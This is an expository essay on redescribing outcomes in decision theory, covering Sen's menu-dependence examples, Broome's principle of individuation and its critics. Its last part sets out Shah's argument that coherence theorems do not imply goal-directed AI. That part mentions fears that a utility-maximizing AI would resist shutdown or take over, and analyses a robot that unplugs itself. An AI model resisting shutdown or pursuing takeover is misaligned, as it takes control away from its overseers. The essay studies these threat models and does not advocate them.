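# Redescribing Outcomes to Make Choices Consistent: Broome's Answer to Sen and Shah's Argument about AI

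## How redescription makes any choice consistent

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose, given what it wants and believes. Much of the theory consists of consistency conditions, which link one choice to another. For example, someone who prefers A to B and B to C should also prefer A to C. Since the 1950s, critics have described cases in which sensible people break these conditions. A common defence is redescription, which splits one outcome into several by adding detail, such as what else was on offer. Taking the last apple in a bowl then counts as a different outcome from taking an apple from a full bowl, so a guest who declines the first and accepts the second has not contradicted herself.

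With enough added detail, though, this defence works for any behaviour, and it becomes unclear what the conditions forbid. Most of the discussion centres on examples from the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen. The philosopher John Broome replied that only some differences justify treating one outcome as two. In 2018 the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah used the same construction to argue that consistency alone does not show that an advanced AI will pursue goals.

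### Menus, rankings and property α

A menu is the set of options an agent chooses from on a given occasion. A choice function C gives the option or options C(S) that the agent chooses from each menu S. The agent's choices may reflect preferences, which compare options two at a time. Preferences are transitive if an agent that prefers a to b and b to c also prefers a to c. A utility function u represents a ranking by assigning higher numbers to better options, and an agent maximizes u if it always chooses an option with the highest number on the menu. Because "greater than" is transitive for numbers, an agent that maximizes a utility function has transitive preferences over whatever the function ranks.

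Economists often start from observed choices and ask whether one fixed ranking could have produced them. The weakest of the usual tests is contraction consistency, or property α, which requires that an agent that chooses an option from a menu still choose it when other options are removed. In symbols, if S ⊆ T, a ∈ C(T) and a ∈ S, then a ∈ C(S). For example, if the best runner in the country lives in Leeds, she is also the best runner in Leeds.

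Breaking α looks odd at first. *Set-Rationalizable Choice and Self-Stability* (2009) gives the example of a diner who chooses apple pie over brownies, then switches to brownies on hearing that there is also crème caramel. No ranking of the three desserts fits both choices, because it would have to put pie both above and below brownies.

### The cake and the tea

Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, described people who do this and seem reasonable. A plate holds three slices of cake, x, y and z, in increasing order of size. The guest who chooses first takes y. When the plate holds only x and y, she takes x. This violates α, because she chose y from {x, y, z} and y is still available when z is gone. She would like a lot of cake, but she thinks it is bad manners to take the biggest slice.

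In Sen's other case, an acquaintance invites someone home for tea, and she would rather go than not. When the acquaintance adds that they could also have some cocaine, she decides to stay away. Staying away was her choice from the menu of three, so by α it should also have been her choice from the menu of two.

Both are cases of menu dependence, in which an agent's ranking of two options changes with what else is on the menu, but they work differently. Bhattacharyya, Pattanaik and Xu (2009), in *Choice, internal consistency, and rationality*, separate menu-dependent criteria from menu-dependent information. The cake guest's criterion is menu-dependent because the rule "not the largest" refers to the other slices. The tea guest's criterion, that she does not want to drink tea with drug users, doesn't refer to any menu, but the menu gives her evidence about the host. They find the same structure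 as the tea guest's case in an older example by Luce and Raiffa (1957), in which a restaurant customer orders fish, learns that the kitchen also serves snails and frog's legs, and changes to steak, reasoning that a restaurant with such dishes will know how to cook steak.

Sen went beyond criticizing α and concluded that nobody can determine whether a choice function is consistent without referring to something outside the choices, such as objectives, values or norms. Baccelli (2013), in *Le comportement et le concept de choix*, supports this by imagining that the polite guest has a twin who makes the same choices and has the same beliefs but doesn't care about manners. Their choice functions are identical, but only the polite guest's choices make sense.

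Baccelli also splits Sen's position into a negative thesis, that every formal condition has defensible exceptions, and a positive one, that a condition binds only given some assumption about what the agent prefers. He accepts the positive thesis and doubts the negative one. He argues that α seems to hold in every case Sen brought against it, once a theorist describes the options as the agent sees them.

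Sen himself partly accepted richer descriptions. In *Maximization and the Act of Choice* (1997), he distinguished a culmination outcome, which is what the agent ends up with, from a comprehensive outcome, which also includes the process of choosing. Baccelli uses a case from that paper. Under an authoritarian government, a liberal reader picks the official newspaper when a dissident one is also on sale, but reads nothing once the dissident paper is gone, because he does not want anyone else to choose for him. His choices violate α if outcomes are only what he reads, but Sen accepted that he can be maximizing a ranking of comprehensive outcomes. This does not make α a workable test of bare choices, since a theorist must already know about the reader's politics to know which detail to add.

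### Describing the options more fully

Neumann (2007), in *Choosing and Describing*, used this to reply to Sen. He argued that Sen's examples rely on descriptions that omit features crucial to the choice, and that the inconsistencies disappear when the descriptions include them. He would add to an option's description the fact that the chooser needs in order to apply the norm, such as how a slice compares in size with the others, but not the norm itself.

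Baccelli and Mongin (2021) show how redescription works in *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?* With the small plate, the cake guest chooses between "x for her and y for the other person" and "y for her and x for the other person". With the large plate, her options are "y for her, and x or z for the other person". The tea guest accepts "tea, when tea is the only offer" and declines "tea, when the host also offers cocaine". The large menu no longer contains the small one in either case. Property α applies only where one menu contains another, so it now holds vacuously.

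Neumann suggested labelling the slices of cake by rank. The small plate then becomes {next-to-largest, largest} and the large plate {smallest, next-to-largest, largest}. Baccelli and Mongin list this among the redescriptions under which α never applies, which appears to be a slip, because the first menu is a subset of the second. Baccelli had made this point himself eight years earlier. The guest takes the next-to-largest slice from every plate, however many slices it holds, so α applies and is satisfied.

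Choices can also violate α when the slices are described by rank. Suppose a guest takes slice y from both plates. His choices are consistent when described by slice, but by rank he took the next-to-largest piece of three and then the largest of two, which violates α. The polite guest's choices have the opposite result, satisfying α by rank and violating it by slice. An observer can't tell from either guest's choices which description to use.

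### The general construction

Rank works as a description because some outcomes remain the same from one plate to the next. Bhattacharyya and colleagues let the theorist specify, for each option x, when choosing x from one menu is indistinguishable, to the agent, from choosing x from another. If the menu never makes a difference, their theory is the same as the original. If it always makes a difference, every choice function can be explained by a consistent ranking.

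The proof of that last claim is short. Replace each option a on menu S by the pair (a, S), which stands for "choosing a from S". The menu S = {a, b} becomes S⁺ = {(a, S), (b, S)}. Then set

u(a, S) = 1 if the agent chooses a from S, and u(a, S) = 0 otherwise.

The agent chooses at least one option from every menu, so the highest utility on each new menu is 1, and the pairs with utility 1 are exactly the agent's choices. The agent therefore maximizes u on every new menu. The ranking is complete and transitive because the ordering of numbers is. Every pair in S⁺ is labeled S and every pair in T⁺ is labeled T, so S⁺ and T⁺ share no members when S and T are different menus. Neither contains the other, so α holds trivially, since it restricts choices only when one menu contains another.

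The argument uses no facts about the options or the agent's reasons, so it would hold even if the agent's choice from every menu were set by rolling dice. The function u also cannot be used to predict choices, because one must see what the agent chooses from a new menu S before one can find u(a, S). Bhattacharyya and colleagues conclude that violations become logically impossible and the consistency conditions are no longer of interest.

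Redescription also removes intransitivity. Suppose an agent chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A. No utility function on A, B and C fits these choices, because A's utility would have to be higher than itself. If the agent must also pick one option from {A, B, C}, any pick violates α, because she rejects each option in one of the pairs. If the description of each outcome includes the menu, the three pairs contain six distinct outcomes instead of three, and the choices no longer form a cycle.

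| Menu | Outcome with utility 1 | Outcome with utility 0 |
|---|---|---|
| {A, B} | A, chosen over B | B, chosen over A |
| {B, C} | B, chosen over C | C, chosen over B |
| {A, C} | C, chosen over A | A, chosen over C |

### Three cents poorer

The traditional argument against such a cycle is the money pump, in which the agent accepts a series of trades that leave her with what she started with and less money. Suppose she holds A and would pay a cent to swap any option for one she prefers. A trader offers her C for A and a cent, and she accepts because she prefers C to A. He then offers her B for C and a cent, and after that A for B and a cent, and she accepts both times. She now has A again and has lost three cents.

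Under redescription, the agent's choices no longer count as intransitive. On the menu "keep A, or pay a cent for C" she chose to pay, so paying has utility 1 on that menu, and the same holds for her choices in the other two trades. She therefore maximized u at every step, even though the three trades left her three cents poorer.

Whether she has lost anything depends on what she cares about. If she cares only about which object and how much money she ends up with, she has lost, because she could have had the same object and more money by refusing every trade. If she enjoys trading, or if an A she got by giving up B is different to her from the A she started with, the three cents bought her something. Similarly, people pay for sightseeing boats that bring them back to the same pier, and nobody thinks they have been exploited.

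Suppose we ask her in advance whether she would pay three cents to end up with A, which she already has, and she refuses. Her refusal is good evidence that she would count the whole series as a loss, but the pair construction accommodates it, as it does any other choice. The new offer is a fourth menu whose outcomes carry their own label, and refusing gets utility 1 there. So the loss cannot show up in u. To call it a loss, one has to claim, on other grounds, that A at the end and A at the beginning are the same outcome for her. That is a claim about what she values, and Sen's thesis was that we cannot do without such claims.

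### Early warnings

Decision theorists saw the danger long ago, mostly while thinking about gambles, and Baccelli and Mongin collect some of their remarks. In 1968, Howard Raiffa considered the proposal to treat winning nothing with regret as a different outcome from winning nothing without it. He complained that with this flexibility, "no longer is zero the same as zero". Amos Tversky wrote in 1975 that, without constraints, one can always interpret the consequences so as to satisfy the axioms, and that the theory then "becomes empty from both descriptive and normative standpoints". A theory that fits all behaviour predicts nothing, and it also gives no guidance on what to choose, because no choice would go against it.

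In 1979, MacCrimmon and Larsson discussed an axiom under which a person's preference for betting on one event over another should not depend on the size of the prize. They observed that the axiom would be a tautology if theorists redefined the consequences after each apparent violation, and they asked for a balance between redefining consequences and "letting a violation stand". Broome tries to say where that balance lies with his rule that outcomes count as different only if the difference makes it rational to prefer one of them.

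Economists have often worried less about this problem. A footnote in *Set-Rationalizable Choice and Self-Stability* mentions Sen's cake example and adds that redefining the alternatives usually avoids the problem. The paper then treats context-independence as a modelling assumption. This is harmless as a working practice, but it leaves open who decides which redefinition is right.

Bhattacharyya and colleagues think the answer vindicates Sen. A theorist can include manners in her description of the cake only if she knows that the guest cares about manners, and which ones. An apparent violation of α is therefore evidence that either the theorist has not described the options as the agent sees them or the agent chooses incoherently. The choices alone cannot show which. Since the theorist may always have missed some concern, the most she can say is that the agent is incoherent if her information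 about the agent's concerns is correct and complete. In *When x Becomes x′*, Hudík reaches a similar conclusion by asking when two options are the same. He defines them as the same for a chooser if they match in every feature the chooser pays attention to, and an observer may be attending to other features.

### Can a better theory fill the gap?

Baccelli and Mongin proposed a stricter way to judge a redescription. They developed each one with the existing tools of decision theory and checked what happened to the threatened axiom, rather than asking whether the new description sounded plausible. They wanted the axiom to imply the puzzling choices, given some of the agent's other choices, and not merely to be compatible with them. An axiom that merely fails to apply to a choice doesn't explain it, much as a scientist who says that the conditions for a test were not met hasn't explained the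 result.

For the cake example, Baccelli and Mongin use a model from Bossert and Suzumura's *External Norms and Rationality of Choice* (2008), in which a norm f specifies the options on each menu that the agent may not choose, and the agent always chooses from the rest. Politeness forbids y when there are two slices, leaving {x}, and z when there are three, leaving {x, y}. Their restated α says that if the permitted part of S lies within the permitted part of T, the agent chooses y from T, and the norm permits y in S, then the agent chooses y from S. The guest chooses y from the three slices, but the norm forbids y when there are only two, so the last condition fails and α again holds only vacuously.

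Bhattacharyya and colleagues make a different objection to the same model, that its agents never break a norm. Someone who loves mangoes and has not eaten one for five years may well take the last one on the tray even though they know it is rude.

In a model that Walter Bossert published in 2001, an option can be a set of possible outcomes. In the tea case, "going for tea" could mean tea in a house without cocaine (a) or tea in a house with it (b), so before the guest knows more, it is the set {a, b}. Staying away is {c} and taking cocaine is {d}. Suppose she ranks {a} above {c}, {c} above {b}, and {b} above {d}, and prefers the uncertain {a, b} to {c}. On the first invitation she chooses {a, b} over {c} and goes. Once the host mentions cocaine, tea can only mean {b}, and from {b}, {c} and {d} she chooses {c}. A single ranking accounts for both decisions. But {a, b} is not on the second menu,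 so the first menu is not contained in the second and α again does not apply.

Baccelli and Mongin count both results as imperfect successes, which is fair for α but seems too harsh for redescription in general. The tea guest's ranking has implications beyond the two choices it was built to fit. Because she ranks {c} above {b}, she should also decline a plain invitation to tea from a host she already knows keeps cocaine in the house. Baccelli had noticed, without the formal model, that if the guest had heard about the cocaine first, she would have declined the later invitation to tea alone, leaving no violation of α to explain. A guest who accepted that invitation would show that the ranking was wrong, whereas no choice could show that the pair construction was wrong.

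Describing the slices of cake by rank even appears to meet their own standard. If the guest takes the next-to-largest of three slices, α implies that she takes the next-to-largest of two, and she does. They set aside a formal theory along these lines, by Baigent and Gaertner, because, they say, it covers only one special class of choices and explains little about norms in general. Those limits are a reason to want a broader theory, but they hardly make this one empty.

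Redescription worked less well for the Allais paradox, a pair of choices between gambles that the economist Maurice Allais defended as reasonable. No agent who ranks gambles by expected utility (the average of the possible outcomes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities) could make both choices. Baccelli and Mongin replaced informal talk of regret and disappointment with formal theories. They found that the usual regret theories preserved the axiom Allais's choices seem to violate but did not yield those choices, while disappointment theory yielded the choices but violated the axiom.

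## Broome's limit on redescription and its rivals

A theorist can build a formal theory on a redescription without knowing whether she was entitled to split the outcome. Broome proposed a rule for deciding this. In *Weighing Goods*, Broome (1991) discussed a man called Maurice. Maurice would rather stay at home than visit Rome, because cities bore him, and would rather visit Rome than go mountaineering, because mountaineering frightens him. But when the choice is between home and mountaineering, he goes mountaineering, because he thinks staying at home would be cowardly. Choosing Rome over the mountains doesn't worry him in the same way, since he considers a trip to Rome cultured.

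Write H ≻ R for "he prefers home to Rome". Maurice's preferences go round in a circle, H ≻ R ≻ M ≻ H, which transitivity forbids. To remove the circle, split home into two outcomes: Hr, staying at home after turning down Rome, and Hm, staying at home after turning down mountaineering. The result is an ordinary ranking:

Hr ≻ R ≻ M ≻ Hm

Most people would probably accept Maurice's distinction. But anyone with circular preferences, whatever their reasons, can use the pair construction in the same way, so Broome needed a rule that could allow Maurice's redescription while ruling out others.

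### Two versions of the limit

Under Broome's principle of individuation, two outcomes are distinct if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other, and otherwise they count as the same outcome. Broome calls such a difference a justifier. Filipović (2024), in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, explains that Broome ties justifiers to goodness. Maurice therefore has a justifier if staying at home is cowardly when he could have gone mountaineering, because cowardice makes the outcome worse. Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, reads the principle as merging Maurice's two ways of staying at home, but that would follow only if cowardice gave him no reason to prefer one to the other.

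In the other version of the limit, theorists may distinguish outcomes as finely as they like, but rationality requires an agent to be indifferent between outcomes that do not differ in any justifier.

One version of the limit restricts descriptions and the other restricts preferences, but they give the same verdicts. Take an agent who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and who says that A is really two outcomes, A₁ when the alternative is B and A₂ when it is C. Her ranking is A₁ ≻ B ≻ C ≻ A₂. Suppose that A₁ and A₂ differ in no justifier. Under the restriction on descriptions, the theorist must treat them as one outcome, so the agent's preferences violate transitivity. Under the restriction on preferences, the theorist may keep them apart, but the agent must be indifferent between them, and transitivity applied to her ranking implies that she prefers A₁ to A₂. She cannot satisfy both requirements,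 so she is irrational under either version. If A₁ and A₂ do differ in a justifier, the theorist may separate them and no requirement of indifference applies, so the agent is not irrational under either version. Broome wrote that "a justifier is simply the opposite of a rational requirement of indifference", and Thoma, in *Decision Theory*, likewise treats the two as serving the same role.

Either version also makes property α a real constraint again. Suppose an agent chooses a from a large menu T, and a smaller menu S contains both a and b. If the change of menu brings no justifier, she must rank a-from-S equal to a-from-T, and b-from-S equal to b-from-T. She ranked a-from-T at least as high as b-from-T, so she must rank a-from-S at least as high as b-from-S. The same holds for every other option in S, so a is still one of her best choices there.

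### The argument against moderate Humeanism

Broome used the limit in a larger argument about a view of rationality that goes back to David Hume. In *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993), Broome describes a Humean as someone who believes that no preference can be irrational, not even a preference for the destruction of the world over a scratched finger. An extreme Humean puts no rational limits on preferences at all. A moderate Humean thinks some patterns of preference are irrational. On this view, preferences about means have to fit preferences about ends, and preferences have to be consistent with one another, for example by being transitive.

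The moderate Humean therefore needs transitivity to rule something out. Without a limit on redescription, transitivity rules out no pattern of choices, and she is no different from the extreme Humean. Broome's limit allows transitivity to rule out some patterns, but it also makes some single preferences irrational. If two outcomes do not differ in any justifier, an agent may not prefer one to the other, however well that preference fits with her other preferences. A Humean cannot accept this, so Broome concluded that the moderate Humean "must either become extreme or cease to be a Humean".

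She may be slightly less constrained than that, because Broome allows her the rule about means and ends, and some requirements of indifference follow from it. Someone who wants only money has no reason to prefer one of two investments that pay the same, and pointing this out doesn't criticize their love of money. But this argument works only when a person's aims are already known, and it fails against someone who insists that the difference between the options matters to them for its own sake.

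### The polite guest and the investor

Sen's example of the polite guest easily passes Broome's test. Taking a slice of cake is rude only when it is the largest on the plate, and rudeness is a plausible reason to prefer one outcome to the other.

Baccelli and Mongin distinguish two senses of "rational". In the thin sense, the guest is rational if her choices fit together given that she wants to be polite. In the thick sense, one must also ask whether politeness was appropriate in the situation, and perhaps what justifies politeness as an institution. They think decision theory should stick to the thin sense, and they would reword Broome's principle so that the only test is whether one can postulate a preference that makes the choice rational. But one can always postulate such a preference, as the pair construction shows, so the reworded principle doesn't rule out anyone's choices. Broome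 therefore needs the thick sense, which requires some view about manners.

Filipović's example of an investor, Herb, is meant to fail Broome's test. Herb is choosing between shares in Fiat, Renault and Volkswagen, and his only objective is a higher return. He hates the idea of buying Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen, or Volkswagen when the alternative is Renault, but Fiat seems a good buy to him when the alternative is Renault. So he prefers Fiat to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen and Volkswagen to Fiat. Splitting the outcome of buying Fiat in two, according to which share he turned down, removes the circle, as splitting home did for Maurice. But a Fiat share pays the same whichever share Herb turned down, so if the return is all that matters, there is no justifier for the split and his preferences are circular.

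Herb is a less clear example than he seems, because his description can be read in two ways. If he wants only a higher return, a moderate Humean can already criticize him, since preferring one purchase of Fiat to the other does nothing for that aim. If he would be miserable holding Fiat after turning down Volkswagen, then he also wants to avoid misery, which makes him more like Maurice.

### What counts as a justifier?

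Filipović presses this point with a variation on the Maurice example. Maurice now prefers mountaineering to staying at home because he knows that at home he would watch a documentary about mountains, and he would feel silly doing so after turning down the real thing. Filipović suspects that Broome would not count feeling silly as a justifier, because Broome argued elsewhere that a comparison can bring new considerations to mind without changing how good an outcome is. But Filipović isn't sure, and it is hard to see how anyone could be, since that would require knowing whether feeling silly makes staying at home worse, and therefore whether Maurice is right to mind it.

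If feeling silly counts, it is awkward for Broome to exclude Herb's hatred, since both are unpleasant feelings that a particular alternative sets off. He would need something like a list of permitted feelings. If feeling silly doesn't count, Maurice can reasonably ask why he should have to ignore something that matters to him to be called rational.

The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez made a more general version of the complaint, which Buchak (2009) summarizes in a review of his *Decision Theory and Rationality*. To apply Broome's principle, a theorist must already know which preferences between outcomes are rational, but she wanted the completed theory in order to find that out.

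This circle is a serious problem for anyone who hopes that decision theory alone will identify the rational preferences, but Broome didn't hope for that. *Weighing Goods* is about the structure of good, and in its preface Broome says that a person's good may or may not be determined by her preferences. He can therefore take facts about goodness from ethics and use decision theory to organize them. This avoids the circle but doesn't settle whether feeling silly is bad enough to count.

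James Dreier, who in *Rational preference* (1996) hoped to keep decision theory as a Humean theory of practical rationality, worried instead that a reason that could make someone's choices rational might not be that person's reason. A second man might make all of Maurice's choices without ever having thought about cowardice or noticed that his preferences go in a circle. A theorist who splits staying home into a cowardly and a non-cowardly version would make this man look consistent when he has made a mistake.

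Baccelli and Mongin think this objection is right, but it succeeds only if the theorist infers the man's preferences from his choices. If she asks him instead, he will say he is indifferent between Hr and Hm, because cowardice means nothing to him. Yet his choices give the ranking Hr ≻ R ≻ M ≻ Hm, so transitivity requires him to prefer Hr to Hm. He therefore violates transitivity, while Maurice does not. Broome's principle can distinguish the two men, provided that the theorist has information about their preferences between Hr and Hm, which their choices don't reveal.

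### Asking the agent

If the theorist has to ask the agent anyway, perhaps she needs only the agent's answers. Lara Buchak, whose classification Baccelli and Mongin use, finds two rules of this kind in the literature. The first, which she draws from Dreier, distinguishes two outcomes if and only if the agent actually prefers one to the other. The second, from Philip Pettit, distinguishes them if and only if they differ in a property that the agent desires or wants to avoid.

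Dreier's rule splits staying at home into different outcomes for Maurice but not for the second man, which seems right. To show that transitivity still constrains Maurice's preferences, Dreier considers comparisons that could never be real choices. Nobody can offer Maurice a choice between Hr and mountaineering, because if mountaineering is the alternative, he is no longer staying at home after turning down Rome. But he can imagine staying at home without being cowardly and ask himself whether he would prefer that to mountaineering. He prefers Hr to Rome and Rome to mountaineering, so transitivity requires him to say yes.

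Mamou replies with the example of Mauricette, who makes the same three choices for different reasons. She loves skiing, so she prefers the mountains to home. She loves Rome even more, but going there when she could have stayed at home makes her homesick. Nothing suggests that she prefers Hr to mountaineering, so she seems to fail Dreier's test even though her choices make sense. Mamou's second example, Alanis, has the same reasons as Mauricette but happens to prefer Hr to mountaineering. She therefore passes the test, though that preference has little to do with her choices. Mamou concludes that passing the test is neither necessary nor sufficient for being rational.

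However, the test applied to both women was designed for Maurice. For them, we need to split Rome into Rome with homesickness and Rome without it. We should then ask whether they prefer Rome without homesickness to staying at home, and presumably they do. Mamou sees that Dreier could ask about more comparisons, but objects that agents would then have to check a great many before they could call themselves rational. That is inconvenient, but it doesn't show that the test gives wrong answers.

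Herb is a bigger problem because, as Filipović observes, he may well have all the imagined preferences that Dreier asks of him, such as preferring Fiat-offered-with-Renault to Volkswagen. One could add suitable imagined preferences to any circle of preferences. Dreier's test rules something out, since the second man fails it, but no pattern of actual choices is enough to fail it. Broome had already said that without requirements of indifference, rationality allows any pattern of practical preferences, meaning preferences between things a person could really choose between. He and Dreier disagree mainly about whether a moderate Humean can accept this.

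Asking also has practical limits. Baccelli and Mongin note that a theorist has to find out whether the agent distinguishes the two outcomes and whether she ranks them as the theorist supposes. A guest may know what politeness recommends and not care. The theorist can ask a guest who is choosing cake, but someone facing Allais's gambles may not understand the question. Baccelli and Mongin still prefer this rule to Broome's, and would use justifiers only as a charitable guess when asking is impractical or unnecessary.

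Pettit's rule handles Herb better. If all Herb wants is a higher return, the two purchases of Fiat share every property he cares about, so they count as one outcome and his preferences are circular. Maurice does care about not being a coward, so the outcomes he distinguishes remain distinct, and no one has to decide whether cowardice is really bad. Baccelli and Mongin doubt that this rule differs from Dreier's, because the properties an agent desires are her reasons for preferring one outcome to another. But people sometimes have preferences that serve nothing they care about, as Herb does if we take him at his word. Thoma agrees that Pettit's rule may distinguish fewer outcomes than Dreier's, in which case the axioms would rule out more preferences.

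Filipović thinks any rule based on the agent's own interests will be too permissive. In one version of his example, Herb expects Italian car shares to do worse than German ones because Italy was subordinate to Germany in the Second World War, and he thinks of this only when the two are side by side. A Humean can reject this preference as unreasonable, since Hume allowed that a preference founded on a false judgement is unreasonable, and Herb's judgement about returns is absurd. The case is harder if Herb has no false beliefs and sincerely minds the pairing for its own sake. Pettit's rule allows this preference, and a Humean may have to accept that Herb is strange but not unreasonable.

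### A complete description from the start

Mamou thinks Broome's argument doesn't count against moderate Humeans, because they need not oppose limits on redescription. Their view concerns preferences under a given description, and deciding which description is complete belongs to a separate theory of representation. A theorist who sets up a decision problem assumes that her description includes everything the agent cares about. If she lists only the money someone could win by drawing a ball from an urn, she assumes that he doesn't also care about the ball's colour. Maurice cannot claim that both the three-outcome and the four-outcome description are complete. He is irrational if the shorter one is complete, but not if the longer one is.

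Mamou also considers whether the choice of description could be made harmless. In Richard Jeffrey's version of decision theory, the value of a broad outcome is the average of the values of the ways it could come about, weighted by their probabilities, so an agent can use broad or narrow descriptions and get the same values. For Maurice,

value(H) = P(Hr given H) × value(Hr) + P(Hm given H) × value(Hm).

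Suppose he values Hr at 10, Rome at 7, mountaineering at 4 and Hm at 0, and thinks that Hr and Hm are equally likely if he stays at home. Then home is worth 5 on average. This gives a transitive ranking, with Rome first, home second and mountaineering third, but it gets two of his three choices wrong, because he stays at home when the alternative is Rome and leaves when it is mountaineering. Once he knows the alternative, the average no longer describes what he is choosing, so someone still has to decide what "home" means in each offer.

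Filipović objects that a complete description doesn't exclude Herb, who can say that the pairing of shares matters to him and belongs in the description. If the theory of representation rules out his description, then he is excluded by that theory and not by the assumption of completeness. Mamou concedes that an argument against Humeanism might still succeed at the stage of choosing a description. He has shown that Broome's limit may belong to a different theory, which leaves open whether we need the limit.

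### Doing without redescription

Filipović would abandon finer descriptions and identify outcomes by what an agent can choose or exchange regardless of the alternatives. On this view, a stolen $100 differs from a gift of $100, but staying at home is the same outcome whatever Maurice turned down. Maurice's preferences are then intransitive, and Filipović concludes that rationality does not require transitivity in every domain.

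One of his reasons is that money pumps ignore fine distinctions. Suppose Maurice has a mountaineering trip. He pays a trader a little to exchange it for Rome, and a little more to stay at home instead. The trader then offers him mountaineering again. Staying at home would now be cowardly, so he pays to go and ends up where he began, with less money. Broome thought this proved nothing against Maurice, because the trader's offer had itself made staying at home worse, as if someone had stolen his shirt and sold it back to him. Filipović answers that the trader needs no trick or secret knowledge, and that a requirement that leaves people open to such trades cannot be justified by the protection it gives. Broome's reply seems to clear Maurice, but it also means Broome cannot use money pumps to defend transitivity between finely described outcomes.

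If transitivity doesn't always apply, something else must guide the choice. Filipović suggests that, when all three options are acceptable, Maurice could take the first acceptable one he meets, and then no trader could lead him in a circle. He calls this the take-the-best heuristic, though his rule is closer to what Herbert Simon called satisficing. Filipović notes that the rule would protect Herb just as well, so treating the two men differently requires asking which rules perform well in which environments. Picking shares by their neighbours is presumably a poor way to earn a return, so Herb's method can be bad even if his intransitivity is not a fault in itself. Filipović admits that most of the work of matching rules to environments remains to be done, and it will require a way to measure performance.

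### Has Broome answered Sen?

Broome can answer Sen's claim that the formal conditions have reasonable exceptions. If rudeness is a justifier, the polite guest's choices are not an exception to α, because taking a slice when it is the largest is a different outcome from taking the same slice when a larger one is available.

Broome accepts Sen's main claim that nobody can judge choices consistent without looking beyond them, and he asks for more than Sen did. To apply Broome's limit, a theorist must know what the agent cares about and judge whether it makes the agent's preference rational. The polite guest's twin makes the same choices about cake without caring about manners. Rudeness makes the outcomes different for both twins, but only the polite twin's preference fits that difference. She is therefore consistent and he isn't, which no one could discover from their choices alone.

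## Shah's argument that any behaviour maximizes some utility function

Some researchers have tried to predict what a very capable AI would be like from the idea of rationality alone. They start from coherence arguments, which conclude that an agent that departs from expected utility theory will follow a dominated strategy, meaning that some other strategy never does worse and is sure to do better in at least one situation. If people could see an AI much more intelligent than any human wasting money in a money pump, the AI could presumably see this too, and would stop. It might leave a flaw alone if fixing it wasn't worth the trouble, but then people shouldn't be able to exploit that flaw either. So the AI should look to us like an expected utility maximizer, and many people think such maximizers are dangerous.

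Shah (2018), in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, accepted that a superintelligent AI would look like a utility maximizer, but argued that any other system would too. The dangers people have in mind come from goal-directed behaviour, which he did not define formally. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, describes it as consistently doing whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely.

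Grace, who disagrees with Shah, begins her reconstruction of the original argument with the premise that whatever you care about, you do best to give those things consistent numerical values and maximize the expected sum. Shah replied that this premise already assumes an agent that cares about something. He thinks the argument works if the agent does care about something and the things it cares about are fairly simple, but he denies that intelligence alone guarantees that an agent will care about anything.

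### Scoring an agent by its own policy

Suppose we know an agent's whole policy, so that for every history h we know which action it would take next. Shah defines

U(h, a) = 1 if the policy takes action a after history h, and U(h, a) = 0 otherwise.

The agent's total utility is the sum of its utility at each step. A robot that twitches left, right, left and then stops scores 1 at each step, for a total of 3. Three left twitches would score 2, and right, left, right would score 0. Every sequence other than left, right, left departs from the policy at least once, so it scores at most 2.

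The argument also holds when there are chance events. Suppose the robot sees a coin land after its first twitch, and its policy is to twitch right next after heads and left after tails. The coin is part of the history, so U can reward a right twitch after heads and a left twitch after tails. The robot then scores 3 however the coin lands. A robot that ignored the coin and always twitched left at the second step would score 2 after heads and 3 after tails, or 2.5 on average.

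Shah pointed out that the construction was not new. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) had used a version of it in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*. They wanted to train AI systems on a reward function learned from human feedback, and needed to show that a suitable function exists. Let H be the set of histories in which the agent behaves as its user intends. If H isn't empty, one can reward the agent every few steps if and only if its history is in H, and an agent that maximizes this reward will behave as intended. They added that a learned model might lack the capacity to represent this function, or might need too much data to learn it. The proof works equally well if H is instead a set of histories in which the agent behaves terribly or just twitches.

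### The robot that unplugs itself

One of Leike's co-authors pointed out a flaw in Shah's version in a comment under the post. The total depends on how long the run lasts, and the agent's actions may change that. Suppose a robot's policy is to unplug itself at the first step and, if it has failed to do so, to twitch. Unplugging itself scores 1 and ends the run. But if the robot waits for one step, which scores 0, and then follows its policy by twitching twice, it scores 2. So the policy does not maximize U.

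This is awkward because a robot that really maximized U would have a reason to stay plugged in. People fear that a maximizer would resist shutdown, but the robot in the example does the opposite.

The repair is to score 0 at every step after any departure from the policy.

| Behaviour | Shah's score | Repaired score |
|---|---|---|
| Unplug at once | 1 | 1 |
| Wait, then twitch twice | 0 + 1 + 1 = 2 | 0 + 0 + 0 = 0 |

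The repaired function works in general. If an agent has followed its policy for k steps and then departs from it, its total stays at k for good. Following the policy for one more step would have given it at least k + 1. Leike and colleagues' version already worked this way, because it scores the history so far and not just the latest action. Shah agreed with the correction and explained that he had been assuming runs that never end, for which either scoring rule works. (Later steps then have to count for less than earlier ones, or every total could be infinite.)

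### Why the axioms don't rule this out

Expected utility theory rests on a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in 1944. It concerns preferences among lotteries, which are lists of outcomes with a probability for each. Some utility function represents an agent's preferences by expected utility if and only if they satisfy four axioms:

- Completeness: the agent prefers one of any two lotteries or is indifferent between them.
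- Transitivity: its ranking of lotteries is transitive.
- Continuity: if L ranks between K and M, the agent is indifferent between L and some mixture of K and M.
- Independence: if it prefers M to L, it also prefers a chance of M to the same chance of L, when it gets K otherwise.

These axioms do not exclude the twitching robot if the world is deterministic and the robot knows what each action leads to. There are then no lotteries to choose between, and the axioms require little more than a transitive ranking of outcomes. When the outcomes are whole histories, Shah can supply such a ranking by placing the history the robot chose above the ones it didn't.

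Shah later put the point more bluntly. If the theorem showed that advanced AI is dangerous, it should also show this for an AI that can predict a deterministic universe perfectly. In that universe, the theorem implies only that the AI's choices are transitive, and it would be very surprising if an AI takeover followed from that.

Shah regards the theorem as a way of describing choices compactly. Describing an agent's choices among ten outcomes pair by pair takes 45 entries. If the choices are transitive, a ranking of the ten is enough. If the agent also chooses between lotteries over these outcomes, there are infinitely many pairs, but ten numbers are still enough if the agent satisfies the axioms. The theorem doesn't restrict which ten numbers they are, so we can't infer from it whether an AI ranks human survival first or last.

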